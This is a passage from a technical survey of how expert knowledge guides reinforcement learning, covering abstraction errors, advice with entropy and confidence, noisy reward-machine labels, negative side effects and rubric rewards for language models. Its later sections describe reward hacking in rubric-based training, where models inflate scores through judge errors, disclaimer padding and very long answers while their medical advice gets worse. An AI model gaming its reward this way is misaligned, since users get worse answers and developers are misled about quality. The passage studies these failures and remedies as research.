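| Merged states | One abstract state covers both sides of a locked door | The same guidance applies where different actions are needed | Yes, if it can observe which side it is on |
| Missing variable | The model leaves out the battery | A plan works in the morning and fails in the afternoon | Usually, if it can sense or remember the variable |
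| False precondition | The robot must sign in at reception before using the lift | The robot makes a needless stop, or gets stuck when reception is closed | Only if it gets stuck or tries skipping the step |
| False effect | A button opens the door, but the button is broken | The next step of the plan never becomes possible | Yes, almost at once |
| Wrong label | A sensor reports "at the office" in the hallway outside | The reward machine counts a delivery that never happened | Only if something else reports how the delivery ended |
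| Over-general rule | "Always take the lift", even when the office is on the same floor | The robot applies good advice where it does harm | Yes, if the rule costs reward and the robot sometimes breaks it |
| Omitted harm | The model does not mention tracks on the floor | The robot leaves tracks on successful deliveries | No |

Mistakes about how the environment works usually show up when an action doesn't do what the model predicts. Merged states and missing variables take longer to find than an action that never works, because they make the same action succeed sometimes and fail at other times. The agent needs many attempts to tell a hidden cause from chance.

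A false precondition may leave no evidence that it is false. For example, an abstraction might include an unnecessary requirement that a delivery robot sign in at reception before each delivery. If reception is always open, the robot signs in, succeeds every time and may never learn that it could skip the stop.

An error can last just as long when an abstraction leaves out an effect of an action. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road. The cars had a sensible rule against hitting obstacles, but their model left out the fact that edging forward startles the birds. Developers later added this fact to the model.

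### Asking for advice where the agent is unsure

Over-general rules are easy to write by accident. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025) give an example from the Atari game Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby. In a version without enemies, their agent learned to play almost optimally without help. They then added a seemingly harmless rule, "whenever you are on a ladder, go up", by raising the estimated value of going up on any ladder. The agent began climbing down ladders so it could climb them again, much as the bicycle-riding agent circled to collect its bonus.

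Their proposed remedy, Relational Active Advice Elicitation, has the agent ask for advice during training. After each round, the agent plays test episodes and computes the entropy of its policy in every state it visits:

H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s).

The entropy of the agent's action choices in a state is zero if it always chooses the same action and highest if it chooses all actions equally often. The agent shows the expert the state with the highest entropy. The expert names the preferred actions and can also say which predicates, or facts about the state, justify them.

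An expert's answer applies to more states when it names the predicates that justify it. In Seaquest, a game in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface for oxygen, the agent might ask about a state described by eight predicates, including two visible divers and low oxygen. If the expert answers only "move up", the advice applies only to states with the same eight predicates. If the expert adds that low oxygen is the reason, the advice applies whenever oxygen is low. The agent could ask three questions in Kangaroo and five in Seaquest.

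The table shows policy fidelity, Golivand and colleagues' term for the share of reference rules that the learned policy satisfies. A dash means they did not run the test.

| Help given to the agent | Kangaroo without enemies | Kangaroo with a monkey | Simplified Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 25% | 21% |
| Reward shaping | 100% | 25% | – |
| Advice written in advance | 100% | 25% | – |
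| Reward shaping and advice written in advance | 67% | 25% | – |
| Answers naming actions only | – | 75% | 44% |
| Answers naming actions and predicates | – | 100% | 75% |

These figures show less harm than the ladder example. Advice written in advance did not lower fidelity by itself, but fidelity fell by one rule out of three when the advice was combined with reward shaping. Fidelity may not capture the problem, since an agent can satisfy "go up on ladders" while climbing the same ladder repeatedly. The experiment also did not test whether asking questions prevents this loop, because the agent that asked questions never played the version without enemies.

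On the harder versions, naming the predicates raised the average return after 300,000 training steps from 40 to 110 in Seaquest, but only from 51 to 55 in Kangaroo. Fidelity is weaker evidence than return because GPT-5 wrote the reference rules. The game with a monkey had four reference rules, so the difference between 75% and 100% fidelity is a single rule.

An answer can itself be too general. "Move up when oxygen is low" would be bad advice with an enemy directly overhead, and the experiments used a version of Seaquest without missiles. Golivand and colleagues describe advice as a soft constraint that the agent can outgrow, because it follows the advice only with a certain probability. But whenever the agent takes an advised action, the update sets that action's value at least a small margin above the value of every alternative. Poor results alone would therefore not make a badly advised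 action rank below the alternatives.

Entropy is also a poor guide to omitted preferences. If the delivery robot chooses the wet floor and the corridor equally often, the entropy at the fork is 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and a question there would give the owner a chance to mention the tracks. Once the robot has learned the wrong route and takes the wet floor 99% of the time, the entropy is only 0.06, and the robot will instead ask about choices it has not yet learned.

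### Advice with a stated confidence

An expert who doubts a rule can say so when writing it. Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, tested this on a 12×12 frozen lake where a fifth of the tiles are holes. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the far corner and 0 otherwise. Before training, an advisor rates some tiles from −2 to +2, and each rating has an uncertainty u between 0 and 1. The method merges these ratings with the agent's initial policy.

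A little uncertainty in the advice can let the agent discover the advisor's mistakes. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.25 for each of its four moves, and the advisor rates the tile on the right −2. With u = 0, the formula sets the probability of moving right to 0, so the agent never tries the tile and cannot discover the mistake if the tile is actually safe. With u = 0.2, the probability is 0.0625, or 0.077 after rescaling the four probabilities to add up to 1, so the agent moves right about once in every 13 moves from that position.

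Hedging is expensive when the advice is right. Without advice, the agent reached the goal in an average of 698 out of 10,000 episodes. When a person rated 10% of the tiles, the average depended heavily on the stated uncertainty:

| Uncertainty u | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful episodes | 9,768 | 8,538 | 6,121 | 3,489 | 1,126 |

At 0.6 and above, the difference from the unadvised agent was not statistically significant. The advisor was one of the paper's two authors and could see the whole map, so these figures show how much hedging hurts when the advice is good, but not how much it helps when the advice is bad.

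An expert's stated confidence also protects only against mistakes the expert suspects, and the ladder rule looked safe to the people who wrote it. Similarly, a building's owner may be equally sure about every floor but right mostly about the one they work on. Dagenais and David recommend calculating the uncertainty automatically, for instance from distance, so that advice about distant places counts for less.

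### Labels that are sometimes wrong

A reward machine can describe a task perfectly and still mislead the agent if the labelling function is unreliable. Even a very good sensor can be wrong surprisingly often when it looks for something rare. Suppose an office has 108 squares, two of them with coffee machines, and a sensor gives the right answer 99% of the time on every square. When it reports a coffee machine, the probability that there is one is

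(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) = 0.65.

An agent that trusted the sensor would often go to the office without coffee. In *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024), the agent instead keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state of the reward machine. After this report of coffee, the belief is 65% "has coffee" and 35% "no coffee yet". The policy receives these probabilities as input, so it can learn when to make sure it has coffee before going on.

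Their method, Prob-IRM, also learns the machine itself from unreliable labels:

1. **Sample possible histories.** The agent draws several versions of each run, including each fact with its estimated probability.
2. **Weight them.** A version that comes up often counts for more than a rare one, which is probably a sensor error.
3. **Fit a machine.** A logic-based learning program looks for the machine with the lowest total cost, which is its length plus the weights of the runs it gets wrong.
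4. **Check it against outcomes.** After each episode, the agent compares its belief with how the episode really ended: in success, in failure or unfinished.

The error in the last step is −log p, where p is the probability the belief gave the true outcome. The agent learns a new machine when the average error since the last relearning exceeds a threshold. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at 0.6, which is the average error if the belief always gives the true outcome a probability of 55%. (The 2024 paper states the rule in reverse, so the agent would replace the machines that fit best.) Other thresholds between 0 and 2 made little difference, because a new machine replaces the old one only if it scores better at explaining the runs.

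The 2024 version stored its estimates in tables and worked only in grid worlds. The 2026 version uses neural networks, and its tests include a continuous environment where the agent must touch coloured balls in a given order. In the main tests, the sensor for the first fact the task required was right in 100%, 90% or 80% of its reports. Prob-IRM performed about as well as an agent with a correct hand-written reward machine, although it took longer to learn. It fell behind only on a task of visiting four places in order, when the sensor was right 80% of the time. A method that learned reward machines without allowing for noise did well on most tasks when the reports were all correct, but much worse when some were wrong. A network with memory but no reward machine never reliably solved the office tasks.

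When every relevant sensor in the coffee task was noisy, the learned machine did better than the correct, hand-written one. With the hand-written machine, false reports of coffee and of the office gradually added up to a belief that the task was over, which ended episodes too early. With the learned machine, this belief built up more slowly. An expert's accurate description of a task can therefore be a poor choice for a robot with noisy sensors.

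With 80% sensor reliability, the method performed well on sequences of up to three places, but performance began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five, because runs without a sensor error become rare as sequences get longer. The belief can also grow without new evidence. If the agent bumps into a wall and stays on the square where the sensor reported coffee, two more identical reports raise the belief from 65% to 96%, although they may repeat the same mistake. Parac and colleagues saw little practical effect from this in their experiments.

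Prob-IRM assumes that the agent knows for certain how each episode ended, for example because a person checks. The preferences it can learn depend on how these outcomes are labeled. As in Krug and Neider's method, the agent cannot learn a rule against wet floors if every delivery counts as a success. If the person marks deliveries that leave tracks as failures, the agent can learn the rule even with an unreliable wet-floor sensor. The owner then doesn't need to write an automaton, but somebody has to judge every training episode.

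A learned machine can also omit a requirement that has always been met. If the only way to the office leads past the coffee maker, the shortest machine that explains the successful runs requires only a visit to the office. Parac and colleagues point out that such a machine fits all the evidence. But if the owner later opens a second door, the robot could earn its reward without bringing coffee. An expert writing the machine by hand would have included the coffee requirement.

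### When an agent can carry out an abstract plan

An abstract model may predict moves that the agent cannot make. *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) defines how accurate the model's predictions must be for an abstract plan to lead to good behaviour in the ground environment.

Suppose the plan tells the agent to go from room z to a neighbouring room z′. Let D(z′) be the discounted probability of leaving z for z′, so that arriving with certainty after t steps counts as γ^t. The abstract action is realizable if the agent has a skill for room z that meets two conditions:

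- (1 − γ) × (predicted D(z′) − actual D(z′)) ≤ β, for every neighbouring room z′
- (1 − γ) × (predicted reward in z − actual reward in z) ≤ α

The skill must meet the model's predictions from every position where the agent can enter the room. In one of the paper's examples, the exit is 11 steps from one entrance and 21 from another. With γ = 0.95, the actual values of D, the discount over those steps, are 0.57 and 0.34. A prediction of 0.6 is nearly right for the near entrance but too high by 0.26 for the far one, so the error comes from treating the room as a single state.

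The abstract model can handle the room divided by an impassable wall by taking into account the previous room as well as the current one. It can then give the exit to room C a probability of zero for an agent that entered from room B. Roderick and colleagues solved the same problem by splitting the room in two.

Realizability alone is not enough, because a model that predicts no progress and no reward would satisfy both conditions. Cipollone and colleagues therefore also require the model to be optimistic. Whatever the agent can achieve in a room, some abstract action must predict at least as much. If both requirements hold, an agent that follows the best abstract plan with suitable skills loses at most

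[α(1 − γ̄) + βN] / [(1 − γ)²(1 − γ̄)],

where N is the number of abstract states and γ̄ is the abstract model's discount factor. The number of ground states does not appear, so the guarantee also covers continuous environments. The agent can learn each room's skill separately and still do well overall.

Like the earlier bound for shaping, this bound is too loose to certify a real model. With three rooms, γ = γ̄ = 0.95 and perfectly predicted rewards, the bound on the loss is about 36 if no prediction of D is off by more than 0.03. But no policy can earn more than 20 in total when rewards are at most 1 per step. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 would require every prediction to be accurate to within about 0.0008.

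The paper also gives an algorithm, RARL, that corrects abstract rewards that are too high. It learns a skill for each abstract action it needs. If the skill earns much less than the model predicts, RARL lowers the abstract reward and plans again. Until then, the inflated reward leads the agent to explore that part of the building. The paper proves that RARL finds a near-optimal policy after a polynomial number of episodes, but it reports no experiments. RARL cannot change the state mapping, and it relies on the expert's transitions being nearly right.

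This repair works against an expert who has a preference. If they favoured the corridor by giving it a higher reward than the environment gives, RARL would treat the excess as an error and remove it once it passed a small tolerance. If they instead gave the wet floor a lower reward than the environment gives, the model would no longer be optimistic and the guarantee would not apply.

### Harms that the model leaves out

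Saisubramanian and colleagues use the term "negative side effects" for unwanted results that an agent produces in addition to the intended ones. A self-driving car that minimises travel time may splash pedestrians as it speeds through puddles. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, spreading them around the house. Each machine was doing its job well according to its own model.

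An agent may observe the scratch it made on a wall without knowing that anyone minds, as Saisubramanian and colleagues point out, so a better sensor doesn't solve this problem. They also note that side effects are easier to identify when they stop the agent from finishing its task.

Learning about these harms usually requires feedback from people, which is slow and often unreliable. Some methods need a person to watch constantly or to supply the correct action each time. Feedback may also be biased or late. If the owner finds the tracks in the evening, the robot has to work out which of the day's deliveries caused them. The owner and the robot may also describe the building differently, so that "keep away from the entrance when it rains" matches nothing in the robot's model.

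Once feedback shows what the harm is, the agent needs a rule for how much performance to give up to avoid it. In a method that the same three researchers published in 2020, the agent learns a penalty for side effects from feedback, then minimises it while keeping its return on the original task within a fixed "slack" of the best possible. For the delivery robot, the wet route's return is 0.0182 higher than the corridor's. With a slack of 0.02, the robot takes the corridor, but with a slack of 0.01 it keeps crossing the wet floor, however strongly the owner objects. If a trolley blocks the corridor, the robot still delivers. Because the method puts the task first, Saisubramanian and colleagues consider it unsuitable for safety-critical harms.

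Some approaches need less feedback. One penalises the agent for making its surroundings differ from their starting state, or from what they would have been if it had done nothing. This might prevent the tracks without anyone mentioning them, but it could also discourage changes that the owner wants, such as opening a window. Another approach forbids the agent to alter any feature that a person might care about, and has it ask permission only if it cannot finish the task otherwise. The robot would then choose the corridor without asking. Both approaches require a model that represents tracks, so neither helps if the expert left out that variable as well as the preference.

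The owner can also change the building instead of the robot. A mat across the wet floor prevents the tracks even if the robot has no representation of them. Saisubramanian and colleagues report that two of them have studied this approach, which they call environment shaping. It requires a person who has noticed the problem and can rearrange the environment.

### What each remedy requires from people

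| Remedy | What a person must supply | Errors it can repair | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several skills for each landmark | An abstraction with usable landmarks | Missing variables that affect success | Impossible landmarks, omitted harms |
| Questions at high entropy | A few answers during training, ideally with reasons | Gaps in the advice where the agent is undecided | Confident mistakes, omitted harms |
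| Stated confidence | An honest estimate of their own uncertainty | Wrong advice that the expert suspects | Wrong advice that the expert is sure of |
| Beliefs and relearned machines | The facts to detect, sensor error rates and a reliable verdict on each run | Wrong labels, an incorrect reward machine | Anything that the verdict ignores |
| Correcting abstract rewards | A good state mapping and nearly correct transitions | Exaggerated rewards | Merged states, false effects, omitted harms |
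| Feedback on side effects | Someone who notices the harm and reports it | Omitted harms | Harms that nobody sees or reports |

The remedies that need the least human attention rely on a signal that something has gone wrong, such as an undecided policy, a disappointing reward or an unexpected ending. A successful delivery across a wet floor produces none of these signals, so somebody has to look at successful runs to find an omitted preference.

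Watching every run is impractical, but an agent could choose a few worth watching. For example, it could show the owner one run with each of the diverse skills that Guan and colleagues' method learns. If one run crossed the wet floor and another followed the corridor, the owner could then say which they prefer.

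## Expert rubrics in language-model training

Developers who train language models cannot read every answer a model writes. In mathematics and programming, they can check answers automatically. For medical advice and other open questions, an expert can write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a particular prompt. A second language model, called the judge, then checks each answer against the rubric. A rubric is a task abstraction because it keeps a few features of a good answer and leaves out the rest.

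### A final-answer check as a sparse reward

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. A final-answer check gives a reward of 1 or 0 only after the last token, so the reward is sparse. The model starts with a far better policy than an untrained agent in DoorKey, but it can still fail every attempt at a hard question.

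A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of G answers to each prompt and compares them. An answer with reward r_i has the advantage

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If all the answers to a prompt get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability that this happens as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where G is the number of answers and p is the chance that a single answer succeeds. With eight answers, the probability is 43% when p = 0.1 and 92% when p = 0.01.

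A final-answer check also omits preferences. A doctor may want an answer to explain a dose as well as state it, but the check gives a correct dose a reward of 1 with or without an explanation.

### A rubric scored by hand

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, treat a final-answer check as a rubric with a single criterion. A longer rubric gives the reward

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j,

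where c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and w_j is the criterion's weight. One of their prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 mEq, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous.

The table applies their rubric, with the weights they used in training, to three invented answers. Answer A states only "150 mEq". Answer B works out 780 mEq from the patient's data and recommends giving all of it. Answer C recommends 150 mEq and explains why a full correction would be risky.

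| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the reduced dose | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's data correctly | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Interprets the base deficit as a reason for caution | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
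| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward (total / 5.3)** | | **0.19** | **0.32** | **0.49** |

The final-answer check gives A, B and C rewards of 1, 0 and 1, so it cannot distinguish A from C. The rubric ranks C first, as a doctor probably would, but it ranks the dangerous answer B above the correct answer A. If the three answers formed a GRPO group, their advantages would be −1.17, −0.10 and +1.27, so training would discourage the bare correct dose much more strongly than the overdose.

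### What a rubric lacks

A rubric has no actions or transitions, so a planner cannot use it to decide what the model should write next. A rubric also has no landmarks, because meeting one criterion is not a step towards meeting another. Its closest counterpart among symbolic abstractions is a labelling function with a fixed reward for each fact.

The model still receives the rubric's reward only at the end of the answer. As Bansal and colleagues explain, GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so the sentence in answer C that warned of overcorrection gets the same credit as the rest. Researchers who call a rubric reward "dense" mean that it can take many values, not that the model receives it at every step.

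Rubric scores are not potential-based either. They change which answer is best, so a rubric's preferences and mistakes both become part of the task.

### The rubric as the reward

Rubrics as Rewards uses the rubric in this binding way:

1. **Write the rubric.** A language model receives the question and a reference answer, and writes a list of criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
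2. **Sample answers.** The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B, writes 16 answers to the prompt without seeing the rubric.
3. **Score them.** In the "explicit" version, the judge checks each criterion separately and the program computes the weighted sum. In the "implicit" version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10.
4. **Update the model.** GRPO compares the 16 rewards and adjusts the policy.

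Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 20,000 prompts in medicine and a similar number in science. The implicit version did best overall. On HealthBench, a test of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, its score was up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than that of a model trained on the judge's ratings without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the relative gain was up to 7%. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

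### The rubric as a hint

A reward for meeting a criterion is useless if the model never meets it. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, therefore also show the rubric to the model as a hint. Their method, RuscaRL, works as follows:

1. **Choose how many hints to give.** Answer i in a group of G sees a share of the criteria equal to

   (G − i) / (G − 1) × 1 / (1 + e^(α(t − t₀))),

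   where t runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end.
2. **Write the answers.** The model answers the prompt with a random selection of that many criteria added.
3. **Score them.** A judge checks every answer against the full rubric, including the criteria the model did not see.
4. **Update the model.** GRPO adjusts the probability of each answer given the original prompt, without the hints.

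With eight answers and the seven bicarbonate criteria, the model would initially be given all seven as hints for the first answer, six for the second, and none for the last. In the main experiments, α = 125 and t₀ = 0.2, so the hints remain almost complete until 15% of the way through training and are almost gone by 25%.

On 500 HealthBench conversations kept out of training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 23.4 before training and 56.4 after training with RuscaRL. It scored 52.0 with the rubric reward alone, so the hints added 4.4 of the 33 points gained. When the prompt contained the full rubric throughout training, the model scored 36.8. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that the model relied too much on the hints, which are absent at test time. RuscaRL's advantage over the rubric reward alone shrank to 1.4 points when the model first learned from example answers, probably because the examples,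 like the hints, helped it find good answers.

There is direct evidence that models meet a criterion much more easily when it is in their prompt. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put the rubric in an untrained model's prompt and measured an average rubric score of 0.75 on medical questions. Without the rubric in its prompt, the model never reached this score in their experiments, however much it was trained.

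RuscaRL gives the model an expert's criteria as hints and also rewards it for meeting them. The expert's preferences therefore continue to shape training after the hints are withdrawn, unlike in methods that fade out an expert's advice and leave only a sparse reward.

*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the rubric only to guide a teacher model, without a judge. The frozen teacher receives the prompt, the rubric and the answer so far, and the student learns to match its probabilities for each next token. This gives the student feedback on every token. Matching the teacher is the student's only training objective, so the rubric is more than advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested a version of this approach with a smaller generation budget, and the student's average score over seven tests fell from 39.2 to 36.6.

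### Hints only where the model is weak

RuscaRL withdraws its hints on a fixed schedule, whether or not the model still needs them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*, use the structure of the rubrics to make this decision. Before training, a language model groups each question's criteria and links the groups to six capabilities that recur across questions, such as explaining causes or assessing evidence. Each update then has five steps:

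1. **Diagnose.** The model writes four answers without hints, and a judge scores them. The program combines these scores with the model's record on similar questions to estimate each capability, S.
2. **Choose a target.** It picks the capability with the largest deficit, max(0, (τ − S)/τ), where τ is a fixed threshold. If τ = 0.6 and S = 0.45, the deficit is 0.25.
3. **Decide whether to help.** The model receives guidance only if there is enough evidence, the deficit is large enough, and its answers rarely or never meet the relevant criteria.
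4. **Write the training answers.** With guidance, four of the eight answers come from adjusted token probabilities, which favour tokens that a description of the capability makes more likely. Otherwise, all eight are unguided.
5. **Update the model.** The program corrects for the guided sampling and can give extra credit to answers that are better on the weak capability than on the rest of the rubric.

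The program repeats the diagnosis before every update, so guidance stops as soon as any condition in step 3 fails. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

| Training | ResearchQA | SQAv2 | GPQA-Diamond | RubricHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.49 | 81.44 | 42.80 | 50.82 |
| Rubric reward alone | 69.37 | 84.02 | 45.20 | 54.93 |
| RuscaRL | 69.27 | 81.24 | 41.92 | 53.08 |
| Rubric structure | 71.92 | 85.84 | 47.60 | 55.01 |

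RuscaRL did no better here than the rubric reward alone, and on two tests it did worse than no training. Zhou and colleagues had found a clear benefit, but mostly on medical questions and with different models, so a fixed schedule may not transfer well between settings.

The evidence for the individual parts of the new method is harder to interpret. On 128 development questions, the full method scored 55.40 and the rubric reward alone scored 54.31. Removing the guidance from the full method reduced its score to 48.37, and removing the extra credit reduced it to 48.48. Adding either part alone to the rubric reward therefore seems to lower the score by about six points, while adding both raises it by only about one.

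### A reward built from a hundred expert judgments

Writing a rubric for every prompt takes a lot of expert time. Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard instead used a small sample of expert judgments to build one rubric for the whole task of rewriting a user's question as a search query.

Subject-matter experts graded about 100 rewrites from 0 to 2, by whether the retrieved documents answered the question, and explained their grades. The researchers turned these explanations into four criteria with weights that the experts helped set: keeping the user's intent (0.35), naming the key entities (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being well formed (0.15). They then checked that the judge's scores ranked rewrites as the experts did.

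During training, the judge gives each criterion 0, 1 or 2 points. A rewrite with scores of 2, 1, 1 and 2 has a rubric reward of 0.35 + 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.15 = 0.75. The total reward is

R = a × retrieval score + (1 − a) × rubric reward,

where the retrieval score depends mainly on how high the documents containing the answer appear in the search results. With a = 0.7 and a retrieval score of 0.4, the total is 0.505.

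| Reward | Groups with differing rewards | Answer document in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | – | 71.91% |
| Success or failure only | 6.5% | 67.96% |
| Graded retrieval score | 41.4% | 71.94% |
| Retrieval score and expert rubric | 44.6% | 74.00% |

The automatic retrieval score produced most of the variation in rewards within a group, and the experts' criteria added little more. But only the versions that included these criteria did clearly better than the unaltered question, while the graded retrieval score alone matched it. Bansal and colleagues conclude that a reward has to be dense enough to produce a learning signal and grounded enough to make that signal lead to useful learning.

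The headline gain of six percentage points is relative to training on success or failure, which made searches worse than using the user's question unchanged. The gain over the unchanged question is about two points. The experiment used Natural Questions, a public collection of general questions with known answers, so it doesn't show how much the rubric helps in finance, where expert judgment would matter more.

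### When the score rises and the answers get worse

A model can raise its rubric score without writing better answers, which is a form of reward hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues separate two causes, errors by the judge and gaps in the rubric. To find judge errors, they give the same answers and rubrics to the training judge and to a panel of three stronger models. To find gaps in the rubric, they ask strong models to compare answers with and without it.

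Their measure of judge errors is the exploitation rate. For each criterion, N is 1 if the training judge accepts it now but did not accept it at the previous checkpoint, 25 training steps earlier. J is 1 if all three panel members reject it. The rate is then

Σ wNJ / Σ wN,

which is the weighted share of newly accepted criteria that the panel rejects. Suppose the judge newly accepts three criteria for the bicarbonate overdose: the formula (1.0), the patient's data (0.7) and the calculation with a reduced dose (0.7). Answer B never mentions a reduced dose, so the panel rejects the last one. The exploitation rate is 0.7 / 2.4, or 29%. Accepting half of a two-part criterion in this way was the most common error, accounting for about a third of the 53,447 cases that Mahmoud and colleagues classified.

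With the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, prevented most of this exploitation, keeping the rate between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

Using a stronger judge did not fix the rubric. On medical questions, the panel compared answers from the model trained with the stronger judge with answers from the untrained model. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

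The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% concerned correctness or things to avoid. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that asks for advice to consult a healthcare provider, which a model can meet by adding a standard disclaimer to every answer. A judge that accepts the disclaimer is applying the rubric correctly, and the padding doesn't lower the score unless another criterion penalizes it.

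The stronger judge still reduced the overall decline in medical quality from 2.26 points to 0.95, so improving the judge is worthwhile even when the rubric has gaps. Mahmoud and colleagues note that their analysis of the rubric's weights is correlational and that they trained each configuration only once. The panel's members are also language models, but they agreed with human experts about as closely as experts usually agree with each other.

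### Replies and remedies

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* identifies another weakness: because the criteria are combined in a weighted sum, a model that misses the most important one can make up the points with several easier ones, as in the overdose example. In medical training with Qwen3-4B, the model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria, which physicians had written about the central decision in each case, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in the text. RuscaRL's score on the physician criteria fell just as far.

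The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, groups criteria so that an answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. In the bicarbonate rubric, one group could contain the recommended dose, the reason for a partial correction and the risk of overcorrection, and the other could contain the remaining criteria. Answer C would keep its reward of 0.49, while A and B would both get 0. The overdose would no longer score higher than the correct dose, but the reward would also be sparser, because A would earn nothing for giving the correct dose.

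Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered a third of the loss on the physician criteria. ProRubric also adds a failure clause to each group, such as one that withholds credit if the answer delays urgent care. With both changes, the model scored 36.8 on the physician criteria and 35.0 on the detailed ones. These results are good evidence that the sum is part of the problem, but the physician score is still 17.3 points below the untrained model's. The failure clauses also supply some of what Mahmoud and colleagues found missing from rubrics, so the two explanations are compatible.

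The damage also depends on the subject. Without a rubric, both of the paper's judges preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained one in writing and dialogue. They disagreed about science.

Another remedy is to vary which criteria count. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for every answer to a prompt, so a model cannot rely on earning the same easy points every time. On ResearchQA, this raised the average score from a stronger judge late in training from 50.4 to 57.4. The best score at any point in training rose only from 67.5 to 69.8, so the main benefit is a slower decline. Stopping training when the score peaks would help more than dropout, if developers could recognise the peak.

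Mahmoud and colleagues track, without a panel, how well a model absorbs a rubric. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely it is to give the same answers without the rubric. When this gap stops closing, the model has stopped absorbing the rubric. The gap tracked the panel's scores closely in all four main runs, whereas the weak judge's scores kept rising after the panel's had peaked.

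Other proposals act at different stages:

- **Before training:** *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric.
- **During scoring:** *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses exact programmatic checks where possible and shows the judge only the context it needs for each criterion.
- **During training:** *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria in response to the model's errors, while keeping the requirements that the original rubric was meant to express.
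- **For detection:** *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives judges known biases, so that researchers can study how models come to exploit them and test methods for noticing it.

Revising a rubric during training, like correcting the rewards in an abstract model, risks treating an unusual preference as a mistake. The revision method needs some way to distinguish the two.

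### Rubrics written by experts and by models

In the most direct comparison, Gunjal and colleagues trained the same model with different rewards on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested each version on 1,000 others.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
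| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model can therefore write a rubric about as useful as a human one if it has a good reference answer. Experts may still be needed, because the reference answer may contain their knowledge. But this result suggests that an expert can sometimes supply that knowledge by writing or approving an answer, which may be quicker than drafting a list of criteria.

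Model-written and human-written rubrics can produce similar scores while using different criteria. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that rubrics written by models without examples shared little wording with human ones and overlapped only moderately in meaning. Newer methods are narrowing the gap. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) generate several rubrics, keep the one that best separates good answers from bad, and then add missing criteria and remove weak ones. Across five tests, the resulting scores agreed with those from expert rubrics 9% better than scores from the best rival method. Training on these rubrics also gave a HealthBench score 4.5% higher than training on another method's model-written rubrics.

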